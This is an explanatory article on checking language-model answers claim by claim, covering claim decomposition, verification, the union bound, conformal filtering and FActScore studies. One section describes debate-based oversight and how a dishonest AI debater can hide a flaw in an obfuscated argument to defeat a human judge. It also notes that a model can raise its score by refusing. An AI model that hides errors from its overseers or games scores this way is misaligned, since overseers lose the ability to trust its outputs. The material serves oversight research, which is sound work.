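# Checking long answers and reasoning claim by claim

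## How an answer is split into claims and checked

Claim-by-claim checking evaluates a long text by splitting it into short statements and judging each one separately. Researchers use it mainly to check the answers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and the reasoning these models write out before answering. A *claim* is a statement that can be true or false. An *atomic claim*, called an "atomic fact" in some papers, is a short claim that carries one piece of information.

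A single score for a whole answer works badly because most long answers mix true and false statements, often within one sentence. *FACTSCORE* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) found an average of 4.4 pieces of information per sentence in biographies written by the ChatGPT of the time, and 40% of the sentences mixed supported and unsupported pieces. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a smaller share of the facts in longer responses is correct, mainly because the model exhausts the facts it can state reliably and then keeps writing.

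Open questions also have no reference answer to check against, as Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) point out in *Factcheck-Bench*. A request to explain how Canada is governed, for example, has many good answers, so someone has to look up the facts in each one. The team's annotators, who knew fact-checking well, needed about an hour and a half to check a 120-word answer and more than four hours for a 400-word one. The team then built a tool that cut the time for a short answer to between 15 and 30 minutes.

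### Origins

The idea predates chatbots and was applied to summaries, which have no answer key either because people write different but equally good summaries of the same news articles. In 2004, Nenkova and Passonneau's *Evaluating Content Selection in Summarization* proposed comparing summaries by *summary content units*, pieces of meaning no bigger than a clause. The units from four summaries about the Lockerbie bombing included one for the accusation against two Libyans and another for the year of their indictment. A unit's importance is measured by its weight, the number of human summaries that contain it, which was four for the accusation and three for the year. A summary's score is the total weight of its units, divided by the highest total possible for that number of units. Nenkova and Passonneau noticed that some units depend on others, since the year of an indictment means little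 without the indictment. They still treated units as independent, which made agreement between annotators easier to measure, and left the connections for later work.

The methods for checking claims came from automated fact verification. For the *FEVER* dataset, Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) had annotators write 185,445 single-fact claims by extracting and altering information from Wikipedia. Other annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information. The team's program retrieved documents, selected sentences from them, and tested for *entailment*, which means that a claim must be true if its premises are true (some checkers score this as a probability). The program found both the right label and the right evidence for 31.87% of claims. When only the label had to be right, it succeeded on 50.91%, compared with about a third for guessing. *A Survey on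 Automated Fact-Checking* (Guo, Schlichtkrull and Vlachos, 2021) describes the field as detecting claims, retrieving evidence, reaching a verdict and justifying it.

Methods for grading reasoning developed mainly in mathematics, where answer keys exist but a right answer can rest on wrong working. A *step* is one unit of a written chain of reasoning. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, asked raters to mark the first step with a major mistake. One model, trained only on whether its final answers were right, made at least one wrong step in 19.8% of the solutions that ended correctly. That figure falls to 7.9% if both raters must see the error and rises to 31.7% if one is enough. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, collected 800,000 human labels on single steps. Models have since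 improved, but Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Reasoning*, argue that final-answer accuracy does little to help researchers find where a model's reasoning went wrong.

### The procedure, with an example

Suppose a resident asks a chatbot whether new street lights have made the town safer, and the chatbot replies: "The town had 200 burglaries in 2023 and 150 in 2024, a fall of 25%. It installed street lights in 2024. So the lights cut burglary." (The town and its figures are invented.)

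*Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) formalizes the common procedure. A decomposer splits each sentence into claims *c*₁ to *c*ₙ. A retrieval module fetches evidence *E*ᵢ for each claim *c*ᵢ, a verifier uses that evidence to label the claim as supported or not supported, and some rule combines the labels. Practical systems add or merge stages. Wang and colleagues use eight stages, the last two of which repair the text. In VeriFastScore, one of the systems that *ElementCheck* (2026) compares, a single small model extracts and verifies all the claims in roughly one pass after the evidence has been gathered.

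Before splitting an answer into claims, the system has to select the sentences worth checking and leave out opinions, questions and remarks such as "as a language model, I cannot". This selection is difficult. In *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, Metropolitansky and Larson (2025) had annotators review answers by Microsoft's Copilot, and 63% of the sentences in the final sample contained a factual claim. They then ran several extraction methods on the same sentences. The method from SAFE, a system that searches the web for each fact, extracted claims from 93.5% of the sentences in which the annotators found none; its instructions do not cover such sentences. VeriScore, which was designed to extract only verifiable claims, extracted claims from just 2.1% of those sentences, but it missed about a third of the sentences that did contain a claim. Metropolitansky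 and Larson's own method, Claimify, extracted claims from 11.7% of the sentences without one and missed 6.1% of those with one. They tested on one dataset with one 2024 model, so the exact figures may not carry over, but any claim missed at this stage goes unchecked, and the final score does not show the omission.

*Decomposition* means splitting a text into atomic claims. The burglary answer splits into five: the two counts, the 25% fall, the installation of the lights, and the effect of the lights on burglary. There is no firm rule for where to stop. Metropolitansky and Larson show that "California and New York implemented a plastic bag ban" splits naturally into one claim per state, but could be split further into claims such as "California exists". Splitting can also remove the connection between claims. Wang and colleagues discuss a chatbot's sentence that Canada is a constitutional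 monarchy "and as such" has no king. Splitting it into one claim about the monarchy and one about the king drops the "as such", and splitting the burglary answer can just as easily drop its "so".

The next step, *decontextualisation*, is to rewrite each claim so that a reader can understand it without the surrounding text. For example, "It installed street lights" becomes "The town installed street lights in 2024", with the town's name filled in. Unclear pronouns are easy to spot, but other missing context can be harder to notice. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example of a podcast about electric vehicles in which a guest, John Smith, defends government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" seems complete, but a search might find that he opposes health care regulation, and the checker would then reject a claim that was accurate in context. They propose to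 count context as missing only when it affects the check. About a fifth of the claims from every method they compared failed this test, because either the fuller wording changed the verdict or the evidence found for the short wording did not support the full one. Human readers found fewer problems in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), for which two of the researchers read 410 machine-generated claims: one misstated the original text, 13 needed their context, and there were three omissions. Both results can be true, because someone reading a claim cannot see what evidence a search for it will return.

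The person, model or program that gives the verdict is the *checker*. The documents or data it uses are the *evidence source*, which may be Wikipedia, the open web or a company's own files. Some claims need no outside source because they rest on earlier claims, their *premises*. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math Reasoning with LLMs* (Mukherjee, Chinta and colleagues, 2025) defines the premises of a step as a set of earlier steps that is enough to verify it, but would not be enough if any one of them were removed. What a claim rests on determines whether it is checked against an outside source, its premises or both. For the test collection of reasoning chains in *A Chain-of-Thought Is as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Jacovi, Bitton and colleagues, 2024), annotators marked every step as needing an outside source, as an inference from earlier steps, or as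 both. Each claim in the burglary answer fits clearly into one of these groups.

| Claim | Goes to | Evidence or premises | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The town had 200 burglaries in 2023 | Search | Police statistics | Supported |
| The town had 150 burglaries in 2024 | Search | Police statistics | Supported |
| Burglaries fell by 25% | Calculator | The two counts: (200 − 150) ÷ 200 | Follows |
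| The town installed street lights in 2024 | Search | Council records | Supported |
| The lights cut burglary | Entailment check | The fall and the installation | Does not follow |

The causal claim fails because it could be false even if both its premises are true. Police might have arrested a busy gang that year, or changed how they record break-ins. Another way to check mathematics and strict logic is *autoformalisation*, which means translating ordinary language into a formal language that a solver or proof checker can process. The translation can go wrong. *LeanPRM* (2026), which translates steps into the proof language Lean, includes a sound step about divisibility that failed only because the translation named a library theorem in a form that the installed version did not accept.

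Many systems use only two verdict labels. Wang and colleagues use four for the relation between a claim and a piece of evidence, adding partial support and irrelevance. Evidence that Elon Musk is head of SpaceX, for example, partially supports the claim that he is its founder, head and chief engineer. Splitting claims more finely removes much of the need for the partial label.

An answer's score depends on the rule for combining verdicts. *Factual precision* is the share of an answer's claims that are supported. If the failed entailment check counts as "not supported", the burglary answer scores four out of five, or 80%. Jacovi and colleagues instead count a chain as correct only if every step is, and by that rule the answer fails. Lightman and colleagues multiply the estimated probabilities that each step is correct, so a single doubtful step lowers the whole chain's score. Factual precision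 is a sensible summary of a list of facts but a poor one of an argument, because the one claim that failed in the burglary answer is the only one that answers the resident's question.

Precision also rewards brevity, because an answer with only one correct fact scores 100%. *Factual recall* offsets this by measuring the share of expected facts that an answer includes, but someone must first decide which facts to expect. F1@K, a measure that *HalluLens* (2025) describes, doesn't need a list of expected facts. It combines precision with recall, and measures recall against a target number of facts, K, based on the length people prefer. The choice of K greatly affects the score. GPT-4 Turbo, a model from 2023, scored 95.0 with K at 64 and 66.4 with K at 178.

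### Four questions about one claim

A checker can test whether a claim is true, whether it is supported, whether it follows from its premises, or whether it matters to the question. Testing one of these does not settle the others, but published scores often have names, such as "factuality" or "correctness", that could cover several. Lee and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, reviewed the measures used for reasoning and found that terms were used inconsistently. They sort the criteria into groundedness in the given information, validity, coherence and utility, and they stress that a step can meet one and miss another.

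A claim is *supported* when the chosen evidence source backs it, whether or not it is true. If a typing error on the police website gives the wrong burglary count, a claim that repeats that count is supported. An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Thorne and colleagues told annotators to label "Shakira is Canadian" as "not enough information" when the evidence was a sentence describing her as a Colombian singer, since a person can hold two citizenships. The result also depends on the type of check. If the system had checked "the lights cut burglary" by searching, it might have found a council press release crediting the lights and marked the answer's one bad inference as supported.

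Whether a step follows from its premises is a separate question. Suppose the true count for 2023 was 180, not 200. The calculator still gets a 25% fall from 200 and 150, although burglary really fell by about 17%. A step that follows from its premises although one of them is wrong is an *inherited error*. Mukherjee and colleagues call it an "accumulation error", and other papers call such errors "propagated". Jacovi and colleagues handle these cases by judging logic and facts separately. In their example, a model gives a wrong population for Texas and then concludes from its own figures that Texas has more people than California. They judge the inference valid and the population figure wrong.

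A claim can also be true without following from the claims before it. The street lights may really have cut burglary, but the last claim still does not follow from the other four. Test collections differ in how they label a true but unjustified step. *LeanPRM* marks it as an error, while ProcessBench, a widely used set of labelled mathematics solutions, does so only if the gap undermines the solution. A checker built to LeanPRM's convention will therefore look too strict when judged by ProcessBench's.

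A search or a calculator cannot check whether a claim is relevant. If the chatbot had added that the town lies on a river, that would be a *filler claim*, a supported claim that does not help to answer the question. Five such claims would raise the answer's precision from 80% to 90%. Some labelling schemes account for relevance. *VersaPRM* (2025) separates good steps from "OK" ones, which are correct but may only repeat earlier information or offer encouragement. Lightman and colleagues let raters mark a step as neutral if it was technically valid but a poor suggestion, or if it was subtly misleading.

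The chatbot left out that burglary fell by 30% over the same period in nearby towns without new lights. At that rate, this town would have had 140 burglaries in 2024, ten fewer than it did. The lights may still have helped, since the town might have done worse without them, but the comparison removes the reason for crediting them. The omission changes no verdict in the table, because only claims in the answer are checked. If the chatbot dropped its last sentence and reported only that burglary fell by 25% in the year the lights went up, its factual precision would be 100%, but most readers would still think the lights had worked. That answer would be a *half-truth*, a true statement that misleads because it leaves out something important. Factual recall would catch the omission only if someone had already put the neighbouring towns on the list of things the answer should contain. F1@K would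 miss it because it counts the facts in an answer without checking which ones are missing.

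## What separate checks can guarantee in theory

Suppose an answer contains 40 claims, and each has a 98% chance of being true. The chance that all of them are true depends on whether errors in different claims are related. If the claims are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't change the chance of an error in another, that chance is 0.98^40, or about 45%. The answer would then probably contain at least one error.

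Claims in one answer are rarely independent. A chatbot that confuses two people of the same name will get the birthplace, the school and the employer wrong together. In the extreme case all 40 claims stand or fall together, and the whole answer is as safe as any one of them, at 98%. In the opposite extreme no two errors ever occur together. Each claim then has its own 2% of cases in which it alone is false, these cases add up to 80%, and only 20% remain for a flawless answer. Nothing worse is possible, because the chance that at least one of several things happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances. This rule is the *union bound*. For claims with error probabilities ε₁ to εₙ:

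P(all claims true) ≥ 1 − (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + εₙ)

The expected number of false claims is 0.8 in all three cases, so factual precision averages 98% whether the chance of a flawless answer is 20%, 45% or 98%. Padding the answer with safe claims raises that average but cannot raise the chance that every claim is true.

Makinson (1965), in *The Paradox of the Preface*, describes a version of this problem. A writer believes every statement in a new book, but also believes that at least one is false, because readers found mistakes in the writer's earlier books. These beliefs cannot all be true, yet each seems reasonable. Makinson tentatively answers that each belief is rational but the whole set is not, so the writer ought to change something. There is no contradiction in terms of probability, because a writer can be 98% sure of each of 40 claims and 55% sure that at least one of them is wrong. The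 mistake is to accept all the claims together because each is acceptable on its own. Makinson (2012), in *Logical questions behind the lottery and preface paradoxes*, calls conjunction a "lossy" rule for this kind of reasoning. A checker makes the same mistake if it reports that an answer is correct because each claim scored above some threshold.

### Chains of reasoning

An argument is *valid* if its premises entail its conclusion, so true premises and valid steps always lead to a true conclusion. The philosopher Ernest Adams studied valid arguments whose premises are only probable. A claim's uncertainty is the probability that it is false, and the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion is at most the sum of the uncertainties of its premises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) traces this result to Patrick Suppes in 1966. It follows from the union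 bound again, since the conclusion can be false only if some premise is false. In the burglary example, the 25% fall follows from two yearly counts. If each count has a 2% chance of being wrong, the 25% figure has at most a 4% chance of being wrong.

This bound needs no assumption about independence. No tighter bound is possible when the premises are consistent and the conclusion needs all of them. So even if each of fifty indispensable premises is 98% certain, the conclusion can be certainly false.

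People can reason successfully from many uncertain premises. Adams and Levine attribute this to redundancy in *On the Uncertainties Transmitted from Premises to Conclusions in Deductive Inferences*. In their example, 629 of 1,000 people in a telephone survey say they are Democrats. The conclusion "exactly 629 are Democrats" depends on every report, and if each report has a 2% chance of being wrong, the uncertainties add up to far more than 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. "At least 600 are Democrats" fails only if 30 or more of the 629 reports are wrong. A refined version of the bound counts each report's uncertainty at one thirtieth, so the conclusion's uncertainty is at most 629 × 0.02 ÷ 30, or about 42%. This weaker conclusion is at least 58% likely however the errors are related, and practically certain if they are independent. Adams and Levine call an inference "deceptively deductive"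 when it looks like pure logic but is safe only because it assumes independence.

A merely plausible step, like the one to "the lights cut burglary", does not meet the validity condition, so the conclusion's uncertainty can exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. To give an upper limit, the sum needs an extra term for the chance that the premises are true and the conclusion is false.

Another approach is to judge each step assuming that all the earlier ones are right. The chance that the whole chain is right is then exactly the product of these conditional probabilities, even if the steps aren't independent. Forty steps at 98% each again give 45%. This is the most favourable reading of the product score that Lightman and colleagues use, but it requires the scores to be real conditional probabilities, and a model's scores may not be. ARES, a checker covered later, estimates a related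 quantity by sampling and bounds the sampling error. The last claim can be true even if an earlier step is wrong, so its own probability can be anywhere from 45% to about 99%. Wallmann and Kleiter study how such intervals widen as an argument gains premises in *Degradation in Probability Logic*.

### Removing claims until the rest are correct

This arithmetic needs a trustworthy probability for each claim, which checkers often cannot supply. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids this requirement by calibrating on whole answers. Its method deletes the least certain claims from an answer until all the remaining claims are correct with a probability that the user chooses. It uses *conformal prediction*, a statistical technique that sets a cut-off based on how the same certainty scores performed on labelled examples.

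The method first gives each claim a confidence score, for instance by generating five more answers to the same question and counting how many contain the claim. People then label the claims in a set of calibration answers as correct or incorrect. For each of these answers, the method finds the lowest safe cut-off, meaning the lowest score above which every claim is correct. Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and the user wants 90% reliability. The method sorts the 99 cut-offs from lowest to highest, takes the 90th, and deletes every claim in a new answer that scores below it. The new answer's own lowest safe cut-off is unknown, but it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of falling at or below the chosen cut-off, in which case all the remaining claims are correct. With *n* calibration answers and an accepted error rate α, the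 chance that all the remaining claims are correct lies between 1 − α and 1 − α + 1/(*n* + 1).

Because the method calibrates on whole answers, it needs no assumption about how errors within an answer are related. It does need the new question and the calibration questions to be *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information, as with random draws from one pool. A change of subject or a new version of the chatbot can break this condition.

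The guarantee also depends on what the people labelling the calibration answers accept as correct. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the answers themselves with the help of Google, and accepted subjective claims as well as factual ones. Finally, the model that joins the surviving claims back into prose must neither add nor drop anything. If it inserts a "therefore", the guarantee does not cover the inference this implies.

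The 90% is an average over questions and possible calibration sets, so it does not apply to any particular answer or topic. Reliability could be much higher on easy subjects and much lower on hard ones. In Mohri and Hashimoto's tests, which used 25 answers for calibration, the achieved rate varied between calibration sets with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points.

The guarantee holds even when the confidence scores are poor, but the method then deletes more claims. With random scores, it would remove many true ones. With the scores based on repeated answers, the share of GPT-4's biographies without a false claim rose from about a quarter to about 80%, and the method kept around half the claims. On competition mathematics, it achieved a gain of about 15 points while removing only a tenth of the claims. The shortened texts can lack important detail. A biography of the Romanian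 activist Zamfir Ralli-Arbore lost his party, his campaigns and his work as a historian, and kept little more than his dates, region and occupation.

Deleting claims one at a time can ruin an argument. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the example of a proof that √2 is irrational, in which "*p*² is even" makes sense only if the earlier line "*p*² = 2*q*²" remains. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem with a stricter standard, under which a sequence of claims is *coherently factual* if each claim can be deduced from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. An annotator who believed that street lights reduce crime could accept the last line of the burglary answer under the original standard, but under the stricter one that line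 fails unless something before it supports it.

The method asks a language model to draw a graph of which claims depend on which. At each cut-off, it removes the risky claims and everything that depends on them, and it calibrates the cut-off on the groups of claims that remain. A simpler variant applies the original filter, then removes any remaining claims that depend on deleted ones. This also leaves coherent text, but it tends to delete more claims than the chosen reliability requires.

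The guarantee of at least 1 − α again requires only exchangeability and calibration labels that judge the groups of claims correctly, so it holds even if the graph is bad. The upper limit also requires that the graph capture the real dependencies and that every original answer contain an error. Labelling whole groups is slow, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues also tried labelling each claim on the assumption that the claims it depends on are true, which relies on the graph being accurate. Cut-offs set with these quicker labels met their targets on competition mathematics when people judged the complete outputs. On a set of word problems, for which the team had only the quicker labels, calibration was somewhat inaccurate.

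On the mathematics problems, the filter kept about 80% of the claims at 90% reliability. The coherent version's output was also a better starting point for a second attempt. GPT models had an error rate of 28% on these questions. When the team set the accepted error rate at 5% and asked the model to fill in the gaps in a filtered answer, errors fell to 10% with the coherent version but only to 26% with the original. The graphs are the method's weak point. GPT-4o, a model from 2024, struggled to draw them for long answers and produced nonsensical ones with loops for biographies. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026), which uses Claude to draw the graphs, still has to assume that a suitable graph can be built for every answer. The standard also doesn't require relevance, so a logically sound digression counts as correct.

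### Arguments that hide their flaw

Calibration also offers little protection against a model that has learned to hide its errors, because its answers no longer resemble the labelled ones. Researchers have studied this problem mainly in *debate*, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. Two models argue for opposite answers. One breaks its case into subclaims, the other disputes one, and the process repeats until the disputed claim is small enough for a human to judge. The judge sees only one path through the argument. Checking all of it may be impossible because, as *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains, a version that people can follow may be too long even for the AI to write out.

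Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that a dishonest debater can defeat it. The dishonest debater can often build an argument that both sides know is wrong, but neither can find the faulty step. Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that a quick test shows to be a product of smaller primes, but that nobody had managed to factor when they wrote. The dishonest debater picks a number X and argues that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater cannot tell which without factoring the number, and splitting the ranges further does not help.

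This *obfuscated argument* is the worst case of the union bound. Suppose exactly one of an argument's million steps is wrong, but nobody knows which. Each step is 99.9999% likely to be right, yet the argument is certainly unsound. A judge who samples a few steps will almost always find them correct, just as in an honest argument. Checking every step would expose the flaw, but only if there is time to check them all and each is simple enough to judge directly.

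Barnes and Christiano concede that the RSA case is too easy to recognise, because a judge could learn to distrust arguments that depend on factoring. They found the same trick harder to spot in arguments about physics, such as what happens to a ball on a string. The dishonest debater picks a subclaim that sounds relevant but would be true about half the time even if the overall answer were wrong, argues that it supports the answer, and repeats the process. A judge can't identify these arguments by their length, because honest ones also grew to dozens of steps and could fail through a single error. Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust an argument only if checking steps at random would probably expose a flaw. The argument must be small, or robust enough that a few errors cannot overturn it, as with the conclusion that at least 600 people are Democrats.

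*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) responds by changing who has to find the error. A *prover* splits its case into subclaims, and an *estimator* only assigns probabilities to them. The prover then picks a subclaim to pursue and predicts whether its estimate is too high or too low. It earns a reward if later estimates, or the final human judgement, show that it was right. Suppose one of 100 subclaims is false and nobody knows which. The estimator can give each subclaim a 1% chance of being the false one. These estimates already imply that the overall case fails. Whichever subclaim the prover picks is almost certainly true, so the estimate is off by only about one percentage point and the prover gains almost nothing.

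The theorem protects against dishonest provers on average, even when their subclaims are too hard for anyone to settle. For an honest prover to win, it must also be able to answer every subclaim correctly, and its argument must be *stable*, meaning that small errors in the subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. If each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion changes with probability at most ρε, so a smaller ρ means a more stable argument. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a drug that two thirds of studies support. Overturning the majority would require flaws in a quarter of the favourable studies, so ρ is 4. An argument that needs all of its *q* subclaims, as long mathematical proofs usually do, has a ρ of *q* by the union bound. The protocol can reject a correct argument if the prover has no stable way to present it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest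 sending mathematical subclaims to a formal proof checker instead and using the debate for claims that rest on many pieces of evidence.

The guarantee also has practical limits. The estimator needs more computation than the prover, by a factor that includes 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims per round. With ten subclaims, that term alone is about a billion, so each round must have few subclaims. The proof also shows only that a good estimator exists. It constructs the estimator from the true answers, which nobody has in practice, so training would have to find it some other way. Experiments with language models are still to come. An earlier version of the main theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which the July 2026 version corrects.

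### Accepting bad steps and rejecting good ones

A checker that has to learn to check reasoning will make mistakes of both kinds. *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026) works out how many it must make. In the paper's model, the learner starts with a list of candidate checkers, one of which is perfect. It sees one chain of reasoning at a time and either names the first faulty step or passes the whole chain. An expert then gives it the right answer.

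Suppose there are 1,024 candidate checkers. A learner that follows the majority of the remaining candidates makes at most ten mistakes, because each mistake eliminates at least half of them. A learner that must never accept a bad step can accept a step only when all remaining candidates accept it. Each good step it rejects may then eliminate only one candidate, so in the worst case it makes 1,023 mistakes. That worst case arises when each candidate rejects exactly one chain and no two reject the same one. If the learner may accept a single bad chain, it can accept every chain until it reaches the bad one, and that one mistake identifies the perfect checker. More generally, when the learner may accept *k* bad steps, the worst-case number of mistakes grows no faster than the (*k* + 1)th root of the number of candidates. The number of extra mistakes caused by strictness also depends on the task.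 For the rules of river-crossing puzzles, a learner can avoid accepting any bad step and still make few mistakes.

A strict checker can be worth using to guide a model as it writes its reasoning, even if it rejects some good steps. If the model gets each next step right half the time, it completes a correct 20-step chain about once in a million attempts. With a perfect checker that makes it retry each rejected step, it would need about 40 single-step attempts. With a learned checker, the combined system returns either a chain or "I don't know", and the chance of a wrong chain depends only on how readily the checker accepts bad steps. When the checker rejects a good step, the model usually just has to try again.

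A wrong rejection can still do harm if it pushes the model towards kinds of steps that were not in the checker's training data. Balcan and colleagues find that a checker should therefore train on the chains that its own decisions produce. For some sets of candidate checkers, a checker trained only on a perfect checker's decisions must either reject many good steps or accept bad ones far more often than a checker trained on the chains from its own decisions.

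These results assume that the candidate checkers include a perfect one and that an expert can judge each step from the question and the steps before it. If a chain's only fault is an omission, the expert has no first faulty step to name. Correct steps that make no progress towards the answer also pass, unless the expert requires progress too.

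## What human labelling shows about claim scores

The guarantees in the previous section depend on people labelling claims correctly. In the 2023 study that introduced the FActScore measure, Min and colleagues tested how consistently people do this and how closely a program can match them. Researchers still reuse the study's prompts and labels, so its design choices affect many later results.

FActScore is factual precision averaged over the prompts that a model answers:

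FActScore = average of (supported claims in the answer ÷ all claims in the answer)

The score excludes refusals, so a model can raise it by refusing to write about people it has little information about. The formula also assumes that nobody could reasonably dispute whether the source supports a claim, that every claim is equally important, and that the source does not contradict or repeat itself. Min and colleagues chose biographies, checked against the English Wikipedia, because these come close to meeting the first and third assumptions. The second is a simplification, since an invented prison sentence lowers the score no more than a wrong middle name.

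### Labelling biographies by hand

The team chose 183 people with Wikipedia pages, spread evenly over five levels of prominence and four world regions, and asked three systems to write a biography of each: InstructGPT, an OpenAI model from before ChatGPT; ChatGPT; and PerplexityAI, which searches the web before it answers. InstructGPT drafted the lists of claims and annotators corrected them, merging claims in 34% of cases and splitting them in 18%. Other annotators then labelled each claim as supported by Wikipedia, not supported, or irrelevant. These annotators were freelancers with fact-checking experience who had passed a two-hour test. Two people independently labelled a tenth of the biographies to measure agreement. Labelling cost about $4 per biography. The shares of claims in the table cover only the prompts each system answered.

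| | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | PerplexityAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts answered | 99.5% | 85.8% | 90.7% |
| Claims per biography | 26.3 | 34.7 | 40.8 |
| Supported (FActScore) | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Not supported | 43% | 32% | 12% |
| Irrelevant | 14% | 10% | 16% |
| Annotator agreement | 96% | 90% | 88% |

Two people labelling PerplexityAI's claims at random in these proportions would agree about 55% of the time, so 88% agreement is far better than chance. At 88%, two labellers would still disagree on about five claims in a typical PerplexityAI biography.

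PerplexityAI's score surprised the team, because a system that copied the right Wikipedia page would have scored 100%. Much of the shortfall comes from irrelevant claims, which count against a system just as unsupported ones do. If those irrelevant claims were excluded, PerplexityAI would have scored about 85%, and ChatGPT about 65%.

Annotators used the "irrelevant" label for two faults. The first was elaborating on an unsupported claim. In a biography of the singer Ylona Garcia, annotators found no support for the claim that she had appeared in a certain television series, so they marked the next claim, that the series is a TV show, as irrelevant. The second fault was writing about the wrong subject. For example, a system asked about John Estes described the actor William Estes. About a quarter of PerplexityAI's biographies contained irrelevant sentences of this second kind, compared with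 about 1% for the other two systems. PerplexityAI had more of them because it often copied search results that had little to do with the prompt. Annotators did not mark all filler claims as irrelevant. Garcia really had appeared on a show called *ASAP*, so "ASAP is a TV show" counted as supported and raised the score.

ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the most prominent people to 16% for the most obscure. PerplexityAI's fell by half, even though it could search. The sample was spread evenly across levels of prominence, and a sample of mostly famous people would have produced higher averages than those in the table. Claims late in a biography were also wrong more often than early ones. Min and colleagues suggest this is because biographies tend to open with details that are common in training data, such as nationality and profession, and because early errors lead to later ones. Zhao and colleagues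 found that models run out of facts they can state reliably, which fits the first reason better.

Citations were no guide to accuracy. PerplexityAI gave one for 36.0% of its supported sentences and 37.6% of its unsupported ones.

These results describe systems from 2022 and 2023. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports newer results on FActScore's biography prompts. An earlier OpenAI model, o3, listed the claims in each answer that were relevant to the prompt, then used web browsing to mark each one true, false or unsure. When the tested models could browse, gpt-5-thinking had an error rate of 1.0% and o3 had 5.7% (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Enabled)*). Without browsing, their rates were 3.7% and 24.2%, and GPT-4o, a model from 2024, had 5.6% (*Average Hallucination Rate (Browsing Disabled)*).

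The models have clearly improved, but part of the difference from 2023 comes from the change in scorer. OpenAI's grader ignores irrelevant claims and can use the whole web. A stricter scorer can give much lower scores on the same kind of task. In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) asked six models for biographies of the same 183 people and found factual precision of 6% to 14%. GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of GPT-4o, scored 13.3%. Their checker used only the Wikipedia passages retrieved for each prompt, which yielded about 11 reference facts per person, and it counted any claim outside those passages as unsupported, even if the claim was true. Most claims were unsupported, and far fewer contradicted the passages.

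### Replacing the annotators

Labelling a biography by hand costs about $4, which is too expensive to repeat for every new model. Min and colleagues built an automatic version, in which InstructGPT splits the biography into claims and a search program finds five passages from the person's Wikipedia page for each claim. A second language model then receives the passages, the claim and the question "True or False?" The team tried ChatGPT and LLaMA 7B, a small open model, in this second role.

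An optional second test hides each word of the claim in turn and uses reference text to estimate how likely the missing word is. The combined checker accepts a claim only if it passes both tests. This helps when a language model relies on a stereotype. For example, LLaMA accepted the false claim that the architect Samuel Oboh is Nigerian, apparently because of his name. Wikipedia describes him as Canadian, and the second test rejected the claim.

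A checker can get a system's average score right while misjudging many individual claims. Suppose a source supports 60 of 100 claims. A checker that wrongly accepts ten claims and wrongly rejects ten others will still give a score of 60%, although a fifth of its verdicts are wrong. Min and colleagues therefore measured accuracy both on the average and on single claims. The error in the average is the gap, in percentage points, between the automatic score and the human one. For single claims they used F1, which combines the share of rejected claims that were unsupported with the share of unsupported claims that the checker rejected. A perfect checker would get 100. Each cell below gives the results for InstructGPT, ChatGPT and PerplexityAI, in that order.

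| Checker | Error in the average | F1 on single claims |
|---|---|---|
| Random verdicts | 7.5 / 8.3 / 21.5 | 52 / 45 / 26 |
| LLaMA with passages | 14.1 / 17.1 / 0.1 | 79 / 62 / 51 |
| LLaMA with passages and second test | 1.4 / 0.4 / 9.9 | 83 / 71 / 53 |
| ChatGPT with passages | 5.1 / 6.8 / 0.8 | 88 / 80 / 66 |

For two of the three systems, random verdicts came closer to the human average than LLaMA with passages did, because 50% is not far from 42.5% or 58.3%. ChatGPT was the best judge of single claims throughout, but for two of the systems its average was further from the human one than the combined LLaMA checker's. Most of ChatGPT's mistakes were accepting unsupported claims, which raised its average, while the LLaMA checker's mistakes largely cancelled out.

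The study's abstract gives an error rate below 2%, but that figure uses the best checker for each system, and no single checker in the table achieves it for all three. Finding the best checker for a new system requires labelling some answers by hand, so Min and colleagues recommend running two checkers and comparing the results. When they did this for 12 models and a set of human-written biographies, the two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.99, and every model scored below the human writers. Labelling those 6,500 biographies by hand would have cost $26,000.

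Most wrong verdicts on single claims came from missing evidence. In 21 of the 30 ChatGPT mistakes examined, the retrieved passages neither supported nor contradicted the claim directly. Checking that an actor did *not* appear in a film, for example, can require reading a whole page. Other passages distracted the checker in five cases, and it misread the right passage in only one.

### Later automatic scorers

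*OpenFActScore* (Lage and Ostermann, 2025) kept the method but replaced the commercial models with open ones, which anyone can download and run. Google's Gemma came closest to the original human scores, with an average error of about four points. Alibaba's Qwen was 0.3 points off for InstructGPT but 18.9 points off for PerplexityAI, so a checker's accuracy on one system is a poor guide to its accuracy on another.

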